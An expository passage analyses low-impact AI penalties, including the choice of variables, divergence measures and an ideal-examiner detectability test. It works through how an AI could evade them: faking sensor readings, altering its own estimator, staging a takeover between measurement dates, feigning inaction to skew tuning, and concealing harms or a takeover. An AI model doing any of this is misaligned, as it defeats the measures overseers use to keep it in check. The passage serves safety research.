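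Economic variables also move together. *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* (2023) finds eight pervasive common factors in 123 monthly series on the US economy, though weaker common components also explain over 5% of the variation in 94 of the series. In a similar collection of British data, *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) attributes 20.7% of all variation to a single factor tied to production and services. An AI that held such factors steady would go much of the way toward meeting many constraints at once. But a clumsy takeover that disturbed one factor would move dozens of series.

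Choosing variables from unrelated domains, such as strawberries and Jupiter's moons, reduces the correlation between them, but the variables also need to respond to a takeover. The rotation of Io is almost independent of Shanghai share prices, but a takeover of the Earth would barely affect it, so measuring it constrains only an AI whose plans reach as far as Jupiter. A useful variable has to change when an AI seizes power and stay stable during ordinary work, and choosing such variables requires some idea of what a seizure of power would look like.

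The model's weakest assumption is that the AI chooses a takeover plan at random. An optimiser searches for plans that satisfy the constraints. If each of a thousand candidate plans has a 0.7% chance of leaving the listed variables undisturbed, about seven of them will do so, and the AI needs only one. Arbital describes this as a general pattern. When a penalty rules out the best plan, the new best plan may be a similar one that the penalty's definition fails to exclude. Adding variables reduces the number of plans that pass, but a more capable AI can search more plans, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

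*Chaining the evil genie* responds to the worry about missed loopholes by arguing that subjugating humanity is only a means to the AI's goal, so the AI will not do it if the penalty exceeds the gain. This argument holds only for plans that the penalty covers, so it does not address loopholes, which by definition escape the penalty.

### Tampering with the readings

If "the Shanghai closing figures" means the signal on a wire, the AI can satisfy the constraint by controlling the wire. Armstrong raised this problem in 2012. He found it more plausible that an AI could take over the cosmos while preserving only the measurements it receives of GDP and cat-picture views than while keeping the actual values the same, and he warned that the measurements "might all be hackable".

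In the reservoir example, the AI could divert the river and replace the water gauge's signal with a fake one that reads "low" 5% of the time. Every cell then has the same probability as with the AI off, so R = 0 and the plan scores 0.99 for every value of μ. The usual precaution of starting with a very large μ therefore fails, because the designer expects the AI to do nothing at that setting but gets a full reservoir with no measured impact.

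More gauges would help if the AI had to falsify each one separately and doing so left traces in other variables, such as a technician's visit. Armstrong also suggested giving the AI a good enough picture of the world that its beliefs are about the river itself rather than the gauge. That would close the loophole, but it would bring back the definition problem the wire was supposed to avoid.

The AI could also tamper with R by modifying the part of itself that estimates probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the answer that an AI committed to low impact would want its future versions to share that commitment, but they do not find this fully reassuring. They recommend defining the estimator abstractly and not as "the output of that box over there", because someone can always alter a box. Even then, a careless definition might leave out the processing of inputs before they reach the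 estimator, and the AI could change R by changing that processing.

Naiff and Goel assume that the agent does not tamper with its world model, which they consider a large assumption. They think the agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its world model than with its reward signal, because changing the reward signal gains it only the signal, while convincing itself that its plans have low impact frees it to pursue its goals in the real world. They know of little research on the problem.

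They do credit the scheme with one advantage, which is that a penalty on the state of the world applies whichever machine causes the change. Some other impact measures limit what the agent itself can do, and an agent can get around those by building a second agent that the limit does not cover.

### Acting before the AI is in control

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to whatever values it wanted. They therefore say the scheme is meant to catch the AI before it begins sweeping changes.

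The dates of the variables therefore matter. If V lists only the values on 31 December, an AI could seize power in March, disturb everything on the list, and restore the forecast values by the end of the year without penalty. Listing every variable for every day would include the March disturbance in R, but it would turn a million variables into 365 million. The penalty for the early steps alone must then outweigh everything the AI could gain afterwards. The penalty also does not prevent a takeover whose early steps look like ordinary business, such as renting computers in a month when many other firms are renting them too.

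### Tuning the scaling factor

Yudkowsky objected that the penalty would push an AI towards more control, for instance through nanotechnology on a massive scale. Christiano's second answer was that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task score lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. The designers need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for anything as drastic as nanotechnology, but low enough for some useful plan that the AI will still carry it out.

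In the reservoir example, doing nothing already scores 0.10, so the AI rejects any plan for which μR exceeds 0.90. Whether a μ exists that permits the pump and rules out the diversion depends on the ratio of their penalties. Writing u₀ for the expected task score of doing nothing, a workable μ exists only if

R_A / R_B < (u_A − u₀) / (u_B − u₀) = 0.80 / 0.89 ≈ 0.90.

The pump's measured impact must be less than about 90% of the diversion's, and with the four cells it is only 6%.

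Even when a workable μ exists, it can be hard to find. Armstrong and Levinstein warn about a sudden jump from inaction to danger, which can happen even with these two plans. If a designer starts at μ = 100 and subtracts 25 each time, the AI does nothing at 100, 75, 50 and 25, then diverts the river at 0. Halving μ works better here, because it reaches 12.5, which is inside the safe range of 0.16 to 23. But if the pump's R were 0.52 instead of 0.035, the safe range would be only 1.20 to 1.54, and halving would skip it, going from 1.56, where the AI does nothing, to 0.78, where it diverts the river.

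The safe range also depends on which variables are in V. With the river and a hundred coin-like variables, the literal formula puts it between about 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹. If a designer started at a million, thinking that was cautious, the AI would behave as if it had no penalty. Simulation would not easily reveal the mistake. Waggoner shows that estimating every cell's probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however many cells there are, so tens of thousands of simulated futures would be enough to estimate R to within about 0.01. At that precision, every plan would appear to have no impact.

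In a 2013 follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong considers an AI that gets a task score of 1 for making at least one paperclip. It can do nothing, make a paperclip or two and little else, or optimise the universe to be more certain of success. The better the AI predicts, the more it tends towards doing nothing. Armstrong considers this a great security feature, since an unexpectedly clever AI would tend to stop. He also notes that people set the weight by watching what the AI does, so an AI could deliberately do nothing to persuade them to set it too low.

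A commenter on that post argued that a single penalty weight may not separate useful plans from dangerous ones. If people find the paperclip, their reaction changes the future, so any useful product carries a large penalty. The AI might do better to make the paperclip and then take over the universe so that nobody learns of the paperclip. A penalty heavy enough to discourage this cover-up would also discourage the useful work. Armstrong replied that the AI would know whether it had taken over the world, and that an AI that couldn't tell the difference couldn't plan a takeover. The commenter answered that the AI could accept a difference as long as the penalty for it stayed small.

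Armstrong's reply is stronger for the penalty in that post, which compares everything the AI can predict about the future, than for a penalty based on a list of chosen variables. With cells, the AI may know that two worlds differ and still receive no penalty for the difference, because both have the same world vector.

The weight can adjust automatically during use, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, but it still needs a good starting value because that method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

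## Choosing a distance between two probability distributions

Once the designers have chosen the variables, the AI needs a rule D to compare its two forecasts of them, P with the AI on and Q with it off. Naiff and Goel ask only for "some divergence", meaning a rule that is never negative and gives zero for identical distributions. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten such rules and warn that the choice can change the conclusion.

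### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two forecasts give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes v. For the river, TV is 0.05 for the pump and 0.85 for the diversion, the same as the crude penalty. Armstrong's 2012 sum over cells is twice this quantity. TV runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to interpret. A value of 0.1, as *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) explains, means that the two distributions differ by at most 10% on any event. It also fixes how well an observer could guess whether the AI was on. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses TV in a similar comparison within teams of language-model agents, to measure how far removing one agent shifts what later agents observe.

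Gibbs and Su give an equivalent definition that explains why TV works in chaotic systems. Suppose we draw one world from each forecast and correlate the two draws in any way that leaves each forecast unchanged. TV is the lowest possible probability that the draws differ. In the earlier rain example, independent draws from identical forecasts differed with probability 0.42, but correlated draws can agree every time, so TV is zero. With cloud seeding, no correlation can bring the probability that the draws differ below 0.60.

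Total variation distance (TV) does not reflect how a shift in probability is spread over outcomes. In an example from Gibbs and Su, ten outcomes are equally likely with the AI off. One plan gives a single outcome probability 0.6 and four others 0.1 each, while another gives five outcomes 0.2 each. Both plans have a TV of 0.5 from the AI-off distribution, although the first comes much closer to determining the outcome.

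### KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, does separate those two plans, at 1.075 and 0.693 nats. Its formula is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) ).

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Suppose a forecaster loses −ln p points whenever something happens to which the forecast gave probability p. KL is then the average extra loss of a forecaster who wrongly believes that the AI is off. For the river:

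- pump: 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.021 nats
- diversion: 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.95) = 2.38 nats

The diversion has 17 times the pump's impact by TV and 115 times by KL, because for small shifts, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift. The order of the arguments also affects KL, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.017 for the pump and 1.99 for the diversion.

KL is not a true distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. When one distribution changes into another in stages, the divergences for the stages can add up to less than the divergence for a direct change. An AI could exploit this if it reset its baseline after every action. It could raise the probability of a low river from 0.05 to 0.90 in 17 steps of 0.05, and the 17 divergences would add up to only 0.13 nats, compared with 2.38 for a single step. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the steps would add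 up to 0.85, the same as a single diversion.

KL, however, adds up over independent variables. Variables that the AI leaves alone contribute nothing, and effects on many variables count in full. TV cannot add up this way because it never exceeds 1. If each plan affected a thousand independent rivers as it affects this one, TV would be above 0.99 for both plans and would barely distinguish them. KL would be about 21 nats for the pump and 2,400 for the diversion. With millions of variables, small effects alone could bring a TV penalty on all of them to its maximum.

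Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each forecast with their even mixture M = ½P + ½Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats P and Q alike and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Its square root is a true distance, as *Two tales for a geometric Jensen--Shannon divergence* (2025) notes, so if the penalty used the square root, an AI would not be able to lower its total penalty by splitting an action into stages. Like TV, JS levels off when the forecasts hardly overlap.

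The choice also changes which values of μ make the AI pick the pump:

| Measure | Pump | Diversion | AI picks the pump for μ between about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.11 and 16 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.021 | 2.38 | 0.04 and 39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0046 | 0.43 | 0.21 and 174 |

All three rank the plans correctly here, and KL and JS leave the designer more room for error in μ.

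### Why KL is infinite on ungrouped worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein reject KL for comparing full descriptions of the world, because these include whether the AI is on. The AI is on with probability 1 given X and 0 given not-X, so the formula contains 1 × ln(1/0), which is infinite by convention. Swapping P and Q still gives an infinite result, because the AI is off with probability 1 given not-X and 0 given X. Every plan, even doing nothing, therefore has an infinite penalty.

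Grouping worlds into cells removes this infinity, but others can appear. If the AI-off forecast assigns some cell a probability of zero, any plan with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing there has infinite KL. The AI could assign every cell a small positive probability, but the penalty would then depend on how small. The penalty for making an event certain is 13.8 nats if its baseline probability was one in a million, and 27.6 if it was one in a trillion.

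Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded Bregman divergences instead, without choosing one or showing that any would work. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function G of the probabilities:

D(P, Q) = G(P) − G(Q) − ∇G(Q)·(P − Q).

The last term extends G in a straight line from Q towards P, and the divergence is how far the true value G(P) lies above that line. With G = Σ p ln p, the divergence is KL. With G = Σ p², it is the squared distance Σ (P(v) − Q(v))², as *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) sets out. The squared distance is the extra loss under the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, and it never exceeds 2. KL comes instead from the logarithmic score, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) leaves out of its main analysis because it allows infinite losses.

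For the river alone, the squared distance is 0.005 for the pump and 1.445 for the diversion. But if the description also includes whether the AI is on, P and Q have no outcome in common, and the formula reduces to Σ P(v)² + Σ Q(v)², which is 0.82 + 0.905 = 1.725 for both plans. TV is 1 for both, and JS is ln 2. A bounded measure makes the penalty finite on ungrouped worlds, but the penalty is still the same for the pump and the diversion.

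Bounded Bregman divergences have another weakness: they depend on irrelevant detail in the description, meaning detail that gives no further evidence about whether the AI is on. *Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) proves that, with three or more outcomes, KL and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences that never change when such detail is added or removed, and KL is unbounded. For example, each time a fair coin that the AI doesn't affect is added to the description, the squared distance halves, as does the largest cell gap.

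JS avoids this weakness because it is an f-divergence, a measure built from the ratio P(v)/Q(v), and a coin flip that neither plan affects leaves that ratio unchanged. It therefore meets the requirement for a bounded measure better than the squared distance does, but only after somebody has grouped the worlds.

### The largest gap in any cell

Besides shrinking as the list grows, Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-gap penalty can miss changes to the listed variables themselves. Let the list consist of N independent fair bits, so that each of the 2ᴺ cells has probability 2⁻ᴺ with the AI off. The AI now fixes one bit. Half the cells double in probability and the other half become impossible, so the gap in every cell is 2⁻ᴺ. The largest gap is therefore 2⁻ᴺ too, while

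TV = ½ × 2ᴺ × 2⁻ᴺ = ½.

With a hundred bits, the measures behave as follows when the AI fixes more of them:

| Bits fixed, out of 100 | Largest cell gap | Total variation | KL(P‖Q), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 90 | 0.001 | nearly 1 | 62 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 69 |

Under the largest-gap formula, the AI can control 90 of the 100 bits for a penalty of 0.001. TV rises sharply over the first few bits, but an AI that has fixed ten can fix the other ninety for almost no extra penalty. KL adds the same 0.69 nats for each bit the AI fixes. This holds only for KL(P‖Q), since KL(Q‖P) is infinite if the AI rules out any cell that the baseline allows.

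### Improbable outcomes

KL and TV can both give a low penalty to a plan that makes a rare disaster much more likely. Suppose a plan raises the probability of a dam burst from one in a million to one in a thousand. TV is 0.001 and KL is 0.006 nats, both below the figures for the pump. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(v) − Q(v))² / Q(v),

divides each squared gap by the baseline probability, so it reacts much more strongly to outcomes that were nearly impossible. It is 1.0 for the dam plan, 0.053 for the pump and 15.2 for the diversion.

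Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested KL and chi-squared penalties on trained agents. They were studying reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. The penalties measured how far an agent departed from a base policy, such as typical human driving. Because this baseline is ordinary behaviour rather than the AI's absence, the results bear only indirectly on value-neutral impact penalties.

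In their simulation of diabetes care, the written reward puts too much weight on saving insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looks normal while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Without a penalty, the agent's true score was −599,000, against −72,600 for the base policy. Penalising unusual doses gave about −74,000, no better than the base policy. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose levels and doses gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. Including the patient's condition in the penalty made far more difference here than the choice of divergence.

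The choice of divergence mattered more in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. When the penalty covered states and actions together, the true score was 9.17 with chi-squared and 6.86 with KL. But in a pandemic simulation, KL scored slightly better than chi-squared when the penalty covered only states (−10.24 against −10.68).

### Wasserstein distance

None of the measures so far depends on how different two outcomes are. Suppose the river is certain to stand at 200 cm with the AI off. One plan is certain to lower it by 1 cm, and another is certain to empty it. For both plans, TV is 1, KL is infinite and JS is ln 2, because neither shares an outcome with the baseline.

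Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, treats probability as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E[ d(V_on, V_off) ].

Here d is a distance between outcomes, and the minimum is over all ways of correlating the two draws. With d in centimetres, W is 1 for the first plan and 200 for the second.

Wasserstein distance can also compare worlds without first grouping them into cells. In *Wasserstein GAN*, a paper on training image generators, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) place two identical distributions on parallel lines a distance θ apart. For any nonzero θ, TV is 1, JS is ln 2 and KL is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is θ. If the choice of line represents whether the AI is switched on, and the position along the line represents everything else, then an AI that changes nothing else has an impact of θ,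 which can be tiny.

Wasserstein distance requires a distance d between any two worlds. If d is 1 for every pair of different outcomes, Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) points out. Whoever chooses d must supply any finer distinction between near and far. If d measures the river's level in centimetres, a drop from 200 to 199 is small. But if water reaches the village's fields only when the river is at 200 cm or above, a distance based on irrigated land would make that drop as large as emptying the river. With several variables, someone must also decide how many centimetres of river level equal a degree of temperature.

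Lindner and colleagues say the comparison rule should distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane, and argue that current rules need some notion of value to do so. Wasserstein distance can distinguish them if the distance d between hurricanes and ordinary weather is large, but that choice of d includes the judgement that hurricanes matter more.

### Comparing only the shapes

Armstrong's 2012 post also proposes ignoring which worlds the two forecasts describe and comparing only their shapes. The idea is that, with or without the AI, "we should expect the same shape to future uncertainty". Without a powerful AI, the future could go many ways, so the forecast is spread over many worlds. An AI that takes control would concentrate the forecast on the few worlds that suit its goal. *The mathematics of reduced impact* lists possible descriptors of shape, including the mean, the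 variance, the highest probability of any world, and the number and shape of the peaks. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, also measures spread.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to list circus prices or match worlds with the AI to worlds without it, and the entropy stays finite even if the two forecasts have no world in common.

The reservoir example shows what goes wrong. The river variable has these shapes:

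| | AI off | Pump | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the river runs low | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Entropy, nats | 0.199 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Variance | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Highest probability of any outcome | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The pump leaves the river normal with probability 0.90, and the diversion leaves it low with probability 0.90. The two distributions have the same shape, because shape does not depend on which outcome is likely. If R is the change in entropy, both plans have R = 0.127, and the AI diverts the river when μ is below about 7 and does nothing when μ is higher.

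The AI can do better still by diverting slightly more water. If it raises the probability of a low river to 0.95, the entropy returns to 0.199, its value when the AI is off. The penalty falls to zero, so the AI will drain the river however large μ is.

Jensen–Shannon divergence also uses entropies, but it mixes the two forecasts first. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) writes it as the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two distributions. This gives 0.692 − 0.262 = 0.430 for the diversion and 0.266 − 0.262, or about 0.005, for the pump. Mixing the forecasts requires matching "low" in one with "low" in the other, which a shape-only comparison doesn't do.

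More descriptors of the same kind would not help, because any statistic that depends only on the list of probabilities stays the same when two outcomes swap labels. The mean does distinguish the plans, at 0.10 and 0.90, but only after someone has chosen a variable by coding a low river as 1 and a normal river as 0. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that descriptors depend on the metric placed on worlds, and hope that a low-impact plan would look similar under many natural metrics.

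Armstrong also suggested multiplying each world's probability by a weight, perhaps one that favours simple worlds, then rescaling the results to add up to 1 and comparing the shapes again. This can break the tie between the plans, but it may rank them in the wrong order. If worlds with a low river get twice the weight of the others, the entropies become 0.314 with the AI off, 0.474 for the pump and 0.206 for the diversion. The pump now has the larger measured impact.

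Another version uses description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a forecast. Armstrong wanted the two forecasts to have descriptions of similar length, and the AI-off forecast to need little extra description once the AI-on forecast is known. One difficulty he noticed is that the shortest description of the AI's world may be the AI's source code plus the fact that it is running. He proposed requiring much shorter descriptions, which might mean discarding some detail. But a short description can still cover a drastic change. In the version with a 0.95 chance of a low river, "the same forecast, with low and normal exchanged" describes exactly what the AI has done.

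Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI might produce a distribution that formally resembles the baseline while the world is in practice heavily optimised for the AI's goal. The AI could at least match the baseline's entropy easily. If it rigs a fifty-fifty election, it removes one bit of uncertainty about the future, but it can restore that bit by tossing a coin to choose the colour of the ballot boxes.

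## Asking whether an observer could tell that the AI was switched on

We can also compare the two forecasts by imagining someone who examines the world years later and tries to work out whether the AI ever ran. If they can't tell, the AI presumably changed very little. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. If we have a partial description of this person but can't tell from all the evidence in today's world whether they existed, they almost certainly had a very low impact.

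The event that the observer is asked about needs to be described with some care. Nobody can tell today whether a serial killer called Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but only because of the detail about his hair, and the murders still had a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by testing for a single physical event, X, the arrival of the signal that starts the AI.

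### The ideal examiner

Armstrong described the test in more detail in another post from 2013, *Reduced impact AI*. The examiner receives slightly blurred positions and velocities for all the particles in a thin slice of the universe 50 years after the AI starts. Any effect that lasts until year 60 has to pass through that slice. Without the blur, an examiner in a deterministic universe could run the physics backwards and work out whether the AI had been on.

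Armstrong's observer is P, an idealised version of the AI's own probability estimator with almost unlimited time and memory. He doesn't use a human observer because an AI might fool any human or leave no humans alive to look. Since P is hypothetical, the AI has only its ordinary estimator, P′, with which to guess the probabilities P would assign.

The strict condition for zero impact is

P(g | X, b) = P(g | not-X, b),

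where g is what the slice turns out to contain and b is background information from before the AI started. The matching penalty is the AI's expectation of the gap, R = E′|P(g | X, b) − P(g | not-X, b)|, which should be zero. Chaotic weather passes this test. A storm in year 50 is no evidence about the AI if it was equally likely either way.

Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the condition may be too strict, because an unbounded reasoner with the whole slice might always detect an AI, however little it did. The size of R is also not a useful measure of how much impact the AI has, because adding a hundred coin tosses that the AI doesn't affect to the data divides R by 2¹⁰⁰. The largest cell gap has the same defect.

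Naiff and Goel restate this penalty to compare a single action with doing nothing, but their formula omits the absolute value. Under their formula, the pump would have an impact of −0.04 on the river, because it makes the most likely outcome, a normal river, slightly less likely.

### How strongly the river counts as evidence

The graded version of the test replaces the difference between the two probabilities with their ratio, P(g | X, b) / P(g | not-X, b). In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published after his death, Turing (2015) calls such a ratio the "factor" for a theory. In his made-up example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. If we learn that a man died in bed, the factor for heart failure is (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3. Multiplying the original odds of 1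 to 4 by this factor gives 2 to 3, or a 40% chance.

In the reservoir example, the examiner knows the AI's plan and is unsure only whether the AI ran. A low river favours X by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18 if the plan was to divert the river, but by a factor of only 0.10/0.05 = 2 if the plan was to use the pump.

No other way of using the data does better. *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) extends a classic theorem about hypothesis tests to show that, for a given expected rate of false alarms, a test based on this ratio detects the most true cases. If X and not-X are equally likely beforehand, the best observer simply picks whichever makes the data more probable, and is right with probability

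(1 + TV)/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two forecasts. Identical forecasts give 50%, which is pure guessing. The even odds are only for scoring the observer. The designers make X almost certain, so anyone who knew that could say "on" every time and nearly always be right without looking.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the expected ratio instead of the observer's accuracy. Writing P(v) and Q(v) for the probabilities of outcome v with the AI on and off, the expected ratio when the AI is on is

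Σ P(v) × P(v)/Q(v) = 1 + χ²(P‖Q),

one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the diversion, that is 0.90 × 18 + 0.10 × 0.105, or about 16.2. With the AI off, the expected ratio is exactly 1 for any plan, an identity that Okada (2026), in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, lists as Turing's theorem.

Ratios from independent observations multiply. If the pump makes the river low on 10% of days instead of 5%, and the observer looks on days far enough apart for the observations to be independent, the expected ratio after n observations is 1.0526ⁿ, which first passes 10 at the 45th observation.

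| | Pump | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio if the river is low | 2 | 18 |
| Ratio if the river is normal | 0.947 | 0.105 |
| Best observer's accuracy after one look | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| Expected ratio after one look, AI on | 1.05 | 16.2 |
| Looks until the expected ratio passes 10 | 45 | 1 |

### The graded measure and its sign

An AI that optimises the world is likely to leave traces everywhere, and one that changes little will leave few. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give P a growing random sample of the slice and define R as the smallest share of the data, ρ, at which the expected ratio exceeds 10, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. They also stop enlarging the sample if the expected inverse ratio exceeds 10, but this cannot happen when the AI averages over futures in which it is on, because the inverse ratio then averages at most 1.

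As written, this R cannot be a penalty, because it falls as impact rises. Suppose 1,000 independent readings of the river survive in the slice. Then R is 45/1,000 = 0.045 for the pump and 0.001 for the diversion. Under the objective U = u − μR, the pump scores 0.90 − 0.045μ and the diversion 0.99 − 0.001μ, so the diversion wins for every μ. A cautious designer who raises μ only increases its lead. Doing nothing scores worst, because no amount of data would show that the AI was on.

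The measure therefore has to be inverted, and the AI's choice depends on how this is done. If the penalty is 1 − R, with zero for a plan that nobody could ever detect, the pump gets 0.955 and the diversion 0.999. These penalties are so close that no value of μ makes the AI choose the pump. It diverts the river when μ is below about 0.89 and does nothing when μ is higher. If the penalty is 1/R, the pump gets 22 and the diversion 1,000, and the AI chooses the pump when μ is between about 0.00009 and 0.036.

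*Reduced impact AI* uses the expected ratio as the penalty, which has the right sign. With one look at the river, the AI would choose the pump for any weight between about 0.006 and 15. But the ratio grows exponentially with the amount of data, whereas a share of the data stays between 0 and 1. Over all 1,000 readings, the pump's expected ratio is about 2 × 10²², and any weight above roughly 4 × 10⁻²³ makes the AI do nothing. Armstrong expected most weights to make the AI either ignore the penalty or do nothing.

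After 45 observations of the pump's river, the expected ratio is 10, yet the best observer is right only about 74% of the time. An actual ratio of 10 would raise a 50% probability that the AI was on to 91%. A few runs in which the river is unusually low give enormous ratios and pull up the average, while most runs provide little evidence.

The gap is wider for the plan that raises the chance of a dam burst from one in a million to one in a thousand. Each look at the dam has an expected ratio of about 2, so four looks are enough to pass 10. An observer would almost always see an intact dam all four times, and would be right about whether the AI was on 50.2% of the time. This sensitivity to rare disasters may be welcome, but it makes R hard to compute by simulation. An AI that simulated the dam plan 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no burst, and would then estimate the ratio at just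 under 1. Okada shows that averages of such ratios can have infinite variance, and that the square root of the ratio is the only power whose variance is guaranteed to be finite under both hypotheses.

### A comparison with differential privacy

Differential privacy, a property of algorithms that publish statistics about people, limits the same kind of ratio for a different purpose. Changing one person's entry in the database must not change the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an observer knows everyone else's entries but gives even odds to two possible entries for the remaining person. No published result can then raise the observer's confidence in either entry above 52.5%.

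For the river, ε is the logarithm of the largest ratio in either direction, which is 0.69 for the pump and 2.89 for the diversion. The dam plan has an ε of 6.9 because the bound covers every outcome, however rare. Armstrong and Levinstein instead average over outcomes.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) argues that differential privacy is best read as a limit, ε, on the causal effect of a person's entry on the output. At ε = 0, the entry has no effect. The paper gives the example of a survey about a genetic disease in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. The algorithm limits the effect of Ada's entry to ε. But Ada's genes also influence Byron's, so her disease status affects the output through both entries, and its effect can be as large as 2ε. An observer can also learn about Ada from Byron's entry, even though his entry has no influence on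 her.

Both points also apply to detecting an AI. Effects that are each too small to notice can add up to clear evidence, as the 45 looks at the river do. A test based on ordinary conditional probability can also pick up evidence of X that the AI did not cause. The random failure of the starting signal is meant to prevent this.

Engineers can achieve differential privacy by adding noise to an output they control, and can prove that the bound holds. The AI instead depends on later events in the world to obscure the evidence that it was switched on, and on its own forecast of how much they will obscure it.

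### Undetectable and unimportant are different things

Suppose the AI scratches a small mark on a granite boulder that otherwise had a one-in-a-million chance of bearing such a mark by year 50. The mark harms nobody and stays legible for centuries. Measured by the expected ratio, this scratch has more impact than diverting the river, even though the random sampling was meant to make such an isolated trace hard to find. A sample with a share ρ of the data includes the boulder with probability ρ, and the ratio is then a million. The average is therefore about 1 + 1,000,000ρ, which passes 10 when ρ is nine millionths.

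Averaging the logarithm of the ratio, which gives the KL divergence, produces a more sensible result here. The threshold becomes ln 10. If the data contain one boulder and 1,000 readings of the river, the examiner needs about 0.1% of the data to detect the diversion, 11% for the pump and 17% for the scratch. But with 1,000 observations of the dam, the examiner needs 39% to detect the dam plan, so it counts as less impactful than the scratch. The raw ratio gives too much weight to the boulder and the logarithm gives too little to the dam, because neither depends on what a burst dam does to the people below it.

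The opposite mistake is more worrying. If someone had murdered the Londoner who left no trace, the murder would be as undetectable today as the victim. *Reduced impact AI* mentions that an AI could make people's deaths more pleasant in ways that nobody could detect later. Presumably, it could also make them more painful without being detected. One commenter pointed out that the AI could also simulate humans without restriction. If those simulations could suffer, their suffering would leave no evidence once the AI had erased them.

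These harms go unpenalised because the test covers only what remains in year 50. An earlier slice would include more of them. Armstrong chose a long delay so that all traces of the AI's activity inside its room would disappear, and said the slice could come sooner if something destroyed the room's contents more thoroughly.

### The incentive to conceal

An AI with this penalty can lower it by doing less or by removing the evidence. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* noticed this in a setup where a bomb destroys the AI's box after an hour. To keep people from learning whether it had made a paperclip, the AI might destroy or subvert the sensors, or wait to make one until seconds before the explosion. The commenter thought this fairly innocuous, and Armstrong replied that his example assumed nobody was observing. Arbital describes a related case in which an AI is built as an experiment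 in AI safety. Without the AI, people would have learned nothing from the experiment, so the AI would have an incentive to minimize what they learn.

Armstrong's main defence is that P represents an ideal examiner, so deceiving people does not lower the penalty if such an examiner could still work out what happened from the particles. A cover-up also usually leaves traces of its own. Comments on *Reduced impact AI* raised the case of an AI that runs amok for 49 years and spends the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that the AI would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and whole societies of people with false memories. It would also have to catch up with light that had already left the solar system. Mirrors could intercept the light, but then the AI would have to hide the mirrors. He suggested making the data more precise further from Earth, where a cover-up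 would be hardest.

The commenter replied that the AI could let the comet in Armstrong's example break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth for those 49 years. Armstrong called this interesting and said he would consider it. They also discussed adding a second slice at 60 years, or making the slice thick enough to cover the whole interval, so the AI could not time its actions to fall between inspections.

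Armstrong's answer is convincing for a takeover of the planet, which would take enormous effort to undo, but less so for small harms. An AI that killed one person who had left few records might need to change only a handful of documents, and 50 years of decay would erase most of the other evidence.

A commenter argued that the amount of blur in the data would have to be almost exactly right, because too much would hide a takeover and too little would make the AI detectable whatever it did. Armstrong thought a wide range of blur would work, since a few actions inside a room are very hard to trace after 50 years, while an AI spreading across the universe is obvious even in poor data. He expected that with too little blur the AI would do nothing, which is safe. His two examples are far apart, though, so they are little help in judging plans in between, such as diverting a river.

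Another commenter worried that the AI might look for flaws in P's reasoning and arrange the future to exploit them. Armstrong replied that P is an abstract definition that the AI cannot physically attack, but agreed that the general problem deserved thought.

### Making the AI's presence uninformative

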